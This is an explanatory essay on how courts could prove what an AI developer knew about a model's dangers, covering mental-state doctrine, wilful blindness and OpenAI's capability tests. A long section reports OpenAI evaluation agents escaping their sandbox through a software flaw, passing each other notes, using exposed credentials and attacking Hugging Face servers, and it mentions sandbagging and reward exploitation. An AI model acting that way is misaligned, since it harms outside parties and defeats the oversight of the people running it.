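# Proving what an AI developer knew about a model's dangers when the test results were unclear

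## Capability tests and the legal meaning of knowing

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release and sometimes again afterwards. These tests, commonly called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. If such harm follows a release, the test results become evidence, because many criminal offences and civil claims depend on what the defendant knew.

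Capability tests are difficult to use as evidence of what a developer knew. A model can fail one test and pass another that measures much the same ability. Lawyers also distinguish between intending a harm, knowing it will happen, consciously risking it and failing to notice the risk, and a defendant can be guilty under one of these standards but not another.

Most large developers announce in advance what they are looking for by publishing a safety framework, a policy that states their tests, safeguards and capability thresholds, meaning the levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies and found that nine had set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define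 and assess their thresholds.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reduce the usual process to four steps: work out how a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to follow one case all the way through. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI is the company behind ChatGPT, and Astra is a model it released in September 2026.)

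OpenAI bases its capability tests on defined threats. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at Critical needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI had to decide what holds novices back. It chose laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. The company calls this a hypothesis, and if it is wrong, the tests based on it measure the wrong thing.

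Four tests serve as proxies for the threat. One consists of 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, covering all five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI has never published the questions, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure on a proxy test is reassuring only if any model able to do the dangerous task would also pass the test.

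Test results also depend on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the best a model can do through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. OpenAI tried several methods and still describes its results as a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could have done with better elicitation, and nobody knows its size when the decision is made. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Separately, a model may recognize that it is probably in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it behaves with real users.

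Whether Astra exceeded OpenAI's "indicative threshold" on this test depends on how its refusals are counted. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, or 63.33%, well below the threshold of 80%, a baseline drawn from the most common answers of human experts. But developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and Astra wholly or partly declined to answer 16 of the questions. OpenAI therefore also reports a score of 90%, which counts all the refusals as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions from its own scores; doing the same here would give about 86%.

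The other three tests did not settle the matter. Astra beat the indicative threshold on two of them. On the third it scored 41.36%, or 45.37% after the adjustment for refusals, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are close to saturation, meaning that strong models now do so well on them that the company can learn little from the scores. It concluded from these results that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion. This is a precautionary classification, which treats a model as over a threshold because tests cannot rule it out. OpenAI had done the same for an earlier model in its *GPT-5* system card, where it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of the ability.

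The capability threshold describes in words what a model could help a novice do. The 80% is a score on one test, which OpenAI chose as a sign of that ability. A model can have the ability even if it scores below 80%, or lack it despite scoring higher.

The release decision comes last. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. They are now judging whether refusals, monitoring and account bans will stop people from using the model's dangerous capabilities, as well as what those capabilities are.

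### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers take much of their vocabulary for states of mind from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the Code as a model for legislatures, and it has legal force only where a legislature has adopted it. According to the law-review article *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), the Code's culpability provisions have shaped American criminal law more than any of its other provisions.

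Purpose is the most culpable mental state. A person acts purposely towards a result when their conscious object is to cause it. Someone who acts knowingly is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, but may not want it. The legal-education site LawShelf illustrates the difference with a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two of its passengers. When all hundred people aboard die, she has killed the two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly.

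Recklessness requires awareness of a risk rather than of a near-certainty. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have noticed, and the failure to notice must be a gross departure from reasonable care. Proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. Where a criminal statute names no state of mind, the *Model Penal Code* sets the minimum at recklessness.

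These definitions apply in criminal trials, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. People who sue for damages generally have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, and in an ordinary civil suit a failure to take reasonable care is negligence even if it isn't gross. Civil courts also use constructive knowledge, which is what a reasonable developer in the same position would have known, whether or not this one did.

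Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm regardless of knowledge or care. Section 2.05 of the *Model Penal Code*, which uses the term "absolute liability", mostly confines it to minor violations and to other statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. Strict liability is more common in civil law. For example, the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) that a company that makes a product covered by someone else's patent infringes the patent even if nobody at the company knows the patent exists.

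Subsection 7 is probably the most important part of section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code* for developers. It concerns knowledge of an existing fact, as opposed to a future result. A person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they honestly believe, even unreasonably, that the fact is false.

The drafters did not say how much probability counts as "high", and developers' own statements rarely help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. That statement is compatible with a probability of 10% or of 90%. Over the following weeks, OpenAI's experts watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. By 1 September, the company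 believed that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A court could easily decide whether OpenAI knew of the ability in September, but would struggle to decide whether it knew in August.

A precautionary classification is ambiguous in the same way. It shows that the developer was aware of a risk and acted on it, but not that the developer thought the model probably had the ability.

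### Wilful blindness

Someone who suspects the truth can try to stay ignorant of it by not looking, and courts addressed this tactic long before AI models existed. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to take the car across. He knew about the compartment but testified that he did not know what was in it. There was evidence that he did not know because he had deliberately avoided finding out. The court's majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are not certain of.

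Four of the thirteen judges dissented, and Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote their opinion. They thought the jury instructions made it too easy to convict. Kennedy wrote that a child who carries home a gift-wrapped parcel for his mother and decides not to look inside is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The dissenters also thought the trial judge should have told the jury that it could not convict a man who actually believed the car contained no drugs.

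The Supreme Court set the test in *Global-Tech*, a civil case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a French company's fryer in Hong Kong and copied it. That fryer had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. He found none that applied and wrote a letter saying so. The French company claimed that Pentalpha had induced American retailers to infringe its patent. A plaintiff must prove knowledge to win that kind of claim, though not to win a claim of direct infringement.

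The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The justices rejected that standard because a known risk is less than a high probability, and indifference involves no active effort to avoid the truth. Pentalpha still lost, and the majority could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

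Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the doctrine was needed, because the steps someone takes to avoid evidence are often good evidence that the person already knew. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the Court had never before let wilful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

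The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Deliberate Ignorance*, now used on the American west coast, has both requirements and also adopts Kennedy's safeguard from 1976. Jurors cannot find that the defendant knew a fact if the defendant actually believed it was false, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". Its commentary cites a case that resembles that of a developer who would rather not run a test. The defendant knew that the ceilings of a condominium building very probably contained asbestos, and avoided finding out.

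### Knowledge of what

The claim that a developer "knew it was dangerous" can be about AI in general, one model's abilities, or the consequences of one release, and each of these claims needs its own proof.

Every company with a safety framework knows that AI in general is risky, and most of them say so in print, but this proves very little about what a company knew of any particular model. Knowing that a model has a particular ability, such as taking a novice through the hard steps of growing a pathogen, is knowledge of an existing fact, so awareness of a high probability is enough. Knowing that the model's release will cause harm is knowledge of a result, which is far harder to show because the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness that the result is practically certain.

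A developer can know that a model has a dangerous ability without expecting it to cause harm. OpenAI said publicly that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and released it two days later because it believed that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm small enough. Anyone could use the company's website to prove that it knew of the ability, but to prove that it knew harm was coming, they would have to show that its leaders did not believe what they wrote about the safeguards.

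What a prosecutor has to prove therefore depends on how the legislature has written the offence. If the crime is knowingly releasing a model that has a certain ability, the prosecutor has to prove knowledge of the ability but nothing about the harm. If the crime is knowingly causing death, knowledge of the ability is not enough. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes a California case in which three courts applied different tests for murder to the same facts about what the defendant knew. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about thirty times before they killed a neighbour. The trial judge thought murder required knowledge of a high probability of death. An intermediate court thought disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state supreme court required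 awareness of endangering someone's life.

Intent to harm is a separate matter, and people rarely allege it against AI developers. It matters mainly when someone else commits the crime. According to Just Security, prosecutors who want to convict a company of aiding a user's crime generally have to prove that it meant the crime to succeed, not just that it knew about the crime and did nothing. In 2014, prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. They did convict managers of Backpage, a website whose staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to disguise them. The developer of a general-purpose AI model looks more like FedEx, because FedEx served the pharmacies the same way it served other customers, and most people use such a model for harmless things.

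### A near miss, under each state of mind

A model can score just below a threshold. One of the tests for Critical ability in biology asks a model to predict how well altered virus shells will package. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.600 on expert advice, and Astra scored 0.528. For three newer tests, OpenAI wrote that choosing a threshold was difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

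Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The main test has a threshold of 80%. A new model scores 77%, the developer releases it without the extra safeguards, and eight months later a man with a year of college biology uses it to make a pathogen that kills four people.

To prove purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that people at the company released the model so that somebody would be hurt or, on a charge of aiding the attacker, that they wanted the crime to succeed, and the 77% figure is not evidence of either.

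A charge of knowingly releasing a model with this ability would depend on what people inside the company took the 77% to mean. The prosecutor would want something like an email from the head of testing saying that the model almost certainly could help a novice, and that another week's work on the prompts would push the score past 80%. The defence would reply that the people who decided to release the model believed it was below the threshold, and the score would be their best evidence. Whose belief counts as the company's is a separate difficulty. A charge of knowingly causing the deaths would be close to hopeless, because a developer with a hundred million users may be nearly certain that one of them will try something terrible and still think it unlikely that anyone will succeed.

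Wilful blindness requires evidence that someone believed the model very probably had the dangerous ability and deliberately avoided confirming it. There would be evidence of both if the head of testing wrote that the model very probably had the ability and that testing a version without refusals would show it, and a manager who agreed cancelled that test to keep the result off file. There would be evidence of neither if nobody had thought the ability likely and the manager cancelled the test because the laboratory was overbooked.

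A near miss on a capability test hurts a developer most when the charge is recklessness. The prosecutor would have to prove that people at the company were conscious of a substantial and unjustified risk that the release would lead to deaths, and that going ahead was a gross departure from acceptable conduct. If the company describes its own scores as lower bounds, a score of 77%, three points under the threshold, is good evidence that they were aware the model might have the capability. Most of the argument would be about whether the risk was justified, given how useful the model was otherwise, what safeguards it had, and what careful developers do after such a score. Such a case is still hard to win. Just Security recounts Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The state argued that executives knew of the design flaw and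 chose to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

In a negligence suit, the families would call experts to testify about what a reasonable developer does with a score like this one. It might repeat the test, try harder to elicit the ability, bring in outside testers, or apply the extra safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra in biology. If further testing would have revealed the ability, the developer had constructive knowledge of it, and the families would not have to prove what its staff believed.

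Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove fault, so they would not need the score for that purpose. They would have to prove the release, the deaths and the connection between them. They would need to prove that connection in every version of the case that rests on the deaths. If the man could have done the same with a library card and a search engine, the model did not cause the deaths. OpenAI uses a similar comparison in its High threshold for biology, which counts only the help a model gives beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

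## The view that a company's records and warnings prove it knew

Several American state attorneys general and some nonprofits argue that AI developers' own records already show what they knew. The fullest version of the argument is in *People v. OpenAI*, a civil suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns a test in July, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) got out of the test and broke into another company's computers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous".

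### Proving knowledge without a confession

Defendants rarely admit that they knew, so courts infer knowledge from the circumstances. The simplest evidence is a warning, and prosecutors relied on official warnings when they charged FedEx over the online pharmacies. A warning is strongest as evidence when it was specific, came before the decision and reached somebody who could act on it. Earlier incidents are also evidence, such as the roughly thirty involving Marjorie Knoller's dogs. Conduct can show knowledge too, because people seldom disguise what they are doing if they see nothing wrong with it, and Backpage's staff disguised their advertisements.

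AI developers also produce evidence when they rate their own models against capability thresholds and when their leaders talk in public about how dangerous AI could become. A rating is a judgement about one model by people who have tested it, whereas a public warning may be about systems that nobody has built yet.

Sometimes a company's files identify a particular victim. In her *Complaint* (2026), a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe accuses OpenAI of consciously disregarding her safety. She wants a court to make the company act on credible threats and warn the people "its own records identify as targets". If she can produce a record that identifies her as a target, she won't need to argue from the general risks of AI. The plaintiffs in the larger cases have to build their proof from many items, most of which have an innocent explanation when taken alone. They also have to show when the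 company learned each fact, because nothing it learned after the harm can show what it knew before.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The company had turned off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' real abilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet.

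The agents could still fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory, and they discovered they could also use it to leave each other notes. On 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test, found users' credentials exposed online, and used them to get in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. An outside review found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

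OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July its investigators realised that their agents were probably responsible. Bonta gives a harsher account, alleging that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both versions, nobody at OpenAI knew at the time that the agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the plaintiffs have to prove that OpenAI knew something else before the attack.

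### What OpenAI's staff had seen

OpenAI's report is probably the best evidence California has, but it is partly a reconstruction, because investigators searched the logs after the attack and found things that nobody had spotted. On 8 May, for example, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get online. OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed at the time, so the attempt shows how the agents behaved but not what the company knew.

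Staff saw some of the signs. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents used Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

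The third sign was the most serious. Heavy activity by the agents knocked Artifactory offline on 4 July. The next day, the staff who investigated found an unauthorised user and evidence that somebody had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the program down, removed the credential the agents had been sharing and blocked the routes they had used. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet a day later.

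The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were exploiting a flaw to get online. That goes slightly further than OpenAI's own account. The team saw forbidden internet access, but OpenAI does not state that the team had worked out how the agents got online. An outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), cannot settle the point because it covered only 26 June to 13 July.

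The events of late June and early July are better evidence of a dangerous ability than most test scores. People can dispute whether a proxy test resembles the real task, but in the ExploitGym run of 26 June, agents found an unknown flaw in a commercial product and used it to make themselves administrators, which is the ability ExploitGym is meant to measure. One of those agents ran on the research model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. By 6 July OpenAI's staff understood the flaw well enough to report it to JFrog, so the company would struggle to argue that nobody there knew what its agents could do.

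OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. That concession is better evidence of negligence than of knowledge. The company adds that when its incident-response leaders dealt with the problem in early July, they did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Other staff had identified the board in June, so California may need to persuade a court that those employees' knowledge counts as the company's.

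Some reports suggest the problem was older. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME magazine that models "have broken out of sandboxes before" and that nobody can patch every hole. If that employee testified and gave dates, California could show that people at OpenAI expected some escapes. The article also cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training who told Reuters that the company did not, by default, monitor models under evaluation. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A plaintiff could use that estimate to show that a precaution was available, but it does not prove that anyone expected an attack.

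Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another OpenAI finding, that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI may therefore have taught its models some of the behaviour that led to the attack. But its investigators found this after the attack, so although it is evidence of a cause, it is not evidence that OpenAI knew beforehand.

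### California's case

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and being a public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

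This is not a criminal prosecution, and the state may not have to prove knowledge for everything it seeks. But knowledge matters a good deal to the accusation of deceit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight. If that was untrue, whether it was a lie or a mistake depends on whether the people who said it knew it was untrue.

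The complaint accuses OpenAI of several states of mind. Its headline claim is that OpenAI "knew" the models were dangerous. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI kept testing "even in the face of evidence" that its sandbox safeguards were too weak, which is closer to recklessness. He alleges that the company "ignored or missed" the signs that agents had escaped. It could have ignored the signs only if it had noticed them, and if it missed them, it did not know. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", an allegation of constructive knowledge, meaning that a reasonable developer would have expected it. Plaintiffs often plead alternatives like this, and California could win on one of the weaker ones without proving the headline claim.

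Bonta's best evidence that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous may be how it handles them. The company puts safeguards on the models it releases and, he alleges, deliberately leaves them off during experiments. OpenAI says a test with the safeguards on would not reveal a model's full abilities, which is a good reason to remove them. But OpenAI built some of those safeguards to stop its models from carrying out high-risk hacking, and a company would be unlikely to build them if it thought the models couldn't do it.

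Bonta also claims that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A long run of escapes would make it hard to believe that the company trusted its sandbox. However, only escapes that staff had discovered before the July attack are relevant, and the total does not show how many of those there were. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from Focal News, a small San Francisco site, put the number in OpenAI's public log at 28. If that is right, the difference is evidence that OpenAI has kept incidents from the public, but it does not show what the company knew in early July.

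Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his description of its answers to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A court might suspect that a company withholds records because they are damaging, or it might accept a more ordinary reason, such as a dispute over how much the state is entitled to see. If Bonta's description is accurate, OpenAI has not given him the internal messages that could best prove what its staff believed.

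In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents about the attack and the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the training beforehand, with a deadline of 14 September, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A dated warning from a named employee would help the states more than executives' speeches. Critics of this approach predict that lawyers will teach staff not to write such warnings down.

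The subpoena followed a letter that fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, sent to OpenAI on 3 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that they asked the company to stop certain hacking tests until it could show it was able to run them responsibly. Not all of these officials have accused OpenAI of knowing about the dangers. In a statement from the Iowa Attorney General's office, Bird accused the company of carelessness, complaining that it had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked someone else.

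OpenAI's answer to California is mostly about what it did after the attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This objection could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. It is less helpful on the question of knowledge, because it implies that OpenAI has identified the problem too and leaves open only when it did so.

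On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has yet tested his allegations at trial.

### Florida and the nonprofits

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, about six weeks before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. A test for hacking or bioweapons would not detect any of these dangers. The claims rest on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

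Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman pursued growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", though it also accuses them of introducing it carelessly. To connect Altman to the harm, it claims that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies and chose which features went ahead. That may show he was in charge, but he could have been in charge without knowing about the product's faults. The Florida Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, contains the more serious accusation that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If Florida can produce one of those warnings and show that Altman read it, its case against him will be much stronger.

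Florida's case also draws on the allegation that OpenAI spent only one week on the safety evaluation of GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model. A hurried test is poor evidence that a developer knew of a danger, because it gives the developer less chance to find one. It is better evidence of negligence. Wilful blindness would be harder to show, because wanting to release a model quickly is different from wanting to avoid learning about its dangers.

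By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Boone. In an October statement about those suits, the company said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Neither Florida's allegations nor California's have gone to trial.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, went further and filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit as an attempt to block the companies from developing AI models. No trial has tested the suit's claims either.

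The nonprofits rely largely on what the companies and their leaders have told the public. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk as comparing AI development to "summoning the demon". It notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits conclude that the companies know that their systems do not reliably act as intended and that there is no dependable way to control them.

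The newest quotation used to support this view comes from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. In an amendment of 10 November, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies that sell shares list what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves against later complaints from investors, so such a warning need not mean that the company thinks the event likely. Still, it would be awkward for Anthropic to deny the risk in court after warning investors about it. The statement is good evidence that the company knew how bad an accident could be, but it gives no probability and identifies no model.

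Altman's remark is even weaker evidence about any particular product, because he made it in the year OpenAI was founded, before the company had built any of the models in these lawsuits.

### What each piece of evidence can show

The table sorts the evidence by whether it concerns AI in general, a model's abilities, or the consequences of a decision. In the Hugging Face case, the decision was to run a test rather than to release a model.

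| Evidence | What it is evidence of | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' warnings | Danger of AI in general | Some are older than the models |
| Anthropic's share-offering papers | Danger of AI in general | About the size of the harm, not its likelihood |
| OpenAI's safeguards against hacking | Abilities of the models it releases | May be a precaution against an uncertain ability |
| Forbidden internet access, late May | What particular agents could do | The team may not have known how they did it |
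| The alert of 27 June | What particular agents could do | On-call staff did not think it serious enough to stop the run |
| Administrator takeover, found 5 July | What particular agents could do | OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem |
| Restarting tests on 7 July | Acceptance of some risk of harm | Not proof that anyone expected an attack |
| More than 80 alleged losses of control | Agents' behaviour and weak sandboxes | Depends on when staff discovered them |
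| Warnings that OpenAI allegedly suppressed | Depends on what they were about | Florida must produce them |
| One-week evaluation of GPT-4o | Mainly care, not knowledge | A short test may find little |
| Answers to subpoenas | Mainly openness, not earlier knowledge | They came after the attack |

### From a general warning to one model

The plaintiffs' main weakness is that much of their evidence is about AI in general. An airline knows that planes sometimes crash, but most of us would not conclude that it knew a particular flight would. Similarly, OpenAI could warn about AI cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as Bonta alleges, without knowing that the model on its servers this July could carry one out. If courts treated general warnings as knowledge about every later model, the companies that spoke most frankly about risk would be the easiest to sue.

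The nonprofits could answer that some dangers are common to all advanced models. If no developer can reliably control any advanced model, a developer who knows this also knows it about the model it is training. This argument is stronger for unreliable behaviour than for abilities, which vary a lot between models. A developer can know that a model might disobey without knowing whether it can break into a well-defended company's computer systems.

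California's better reply is that a company that has given general warnings about a danger is more likely to recognize a specific sign of it. A company that had never considered the matter might mistake an agent's unexpected appearance on the internet for a configuration error. OpenAI had warned for years that AI could carry out cyberattacks, and then its staff watched agents get past their restrictions, move through its network and take over a piece of its software. The earlier warnings make it harder to believe that nobody understood what they were seeing.

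OpenAI can point out that it acted on what it found. It rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the known routes, and on 6 July three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt version failed. The agents got out two days later through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. If the staff honestly believed the sandbox would now contain the agents, they did not know it would fail. California would reply that these agents had just found one unknown flaw in Artifactory, and that OpenAI gave them access to the same program again within days. That is a strong argument that OpenAI was aware of a risk and took it, but it does not prove that anyone thought an attack on an outsider was practically certain, or even probable.

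One item in OpenAI's report could change this. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face during unrelated research. OpenAI has not reported that anyone noticed at the time. An email showing that someone did would mean the company knew, before it restarted the tests, that its agents could get out and use other people's credentials on the platform they later attacked.

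## The view that an unclear result is not knowledge

In the developers' view, a company does not know that its model is dangerous if it tests the model, gets an unclear result and judges it honestly. If the judgement is wrong and somebody gets hurt, the company made a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but the harm cannot change what its staff believed beforehand. This fits the *Model Penal Code*'s exception for honest beliefs, even unreasonable ones.

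Someone has to judge whether each model has reached a capability threshold, because no test measures this directly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, calls this decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Two competent people could weigh the same results differently. If a court treated the one who got it wrong as having known the truth, it would be punishing an error as if it were a lie.

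Developers can also complain that the states' approach treats caution as an admission of knowledge. A company that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a dangerous ability has done what most of its critics ask for. If its lawyers expect a prosecutor to cite that decision as proof that the company knew of the danger, they will advise it to be less cautious next time, or at least less open.

All this answers a charge that depends on knowledge. It is a much weaker answer to a claim of recklessness or negligence.

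### Judging a decision after the harm

Developers fear that juries will judge them by what happened afterwards, and an experiment supports that fear. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group considered in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, whether the city should take the precaution. Another group saw comparable evidence as if at a trial, after a flood had damaged the property, and decided whether the city had been negligent.

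Of the people judging in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of those judging afterwards thought it was negligent not to. Those who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability. A third group judged the case after the flood with instructions meant to counteract hindsight bias, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of the group that judged afterwards without the instructions.

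Jurors who hear that a model scored 77% against a threshold of 80%, and that a man then used it to kill four people, will probably struggle to see the score as the developer saw it. But the experiment was about negligence, whereas knowledge depends on what particular people believed, which their messages may show directly. Hindsight is a greater danger when there are no such messages and the jury has to infer the belief from the test results. The experiment also doesn't show that the people who judged in advance were right, since they may have taken the risk of a flood too lightly.

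### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A dispute in February 2026 is a good test of the developers' view because nobody had come to harm, so hindsight cannot explain the critics' disagreement with the company. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

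According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the rating rested on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all of them. One test uses hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions. Another, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent for a High rating. The third, Cyber Range, has models carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. The improvement was larger on this test, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, though a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

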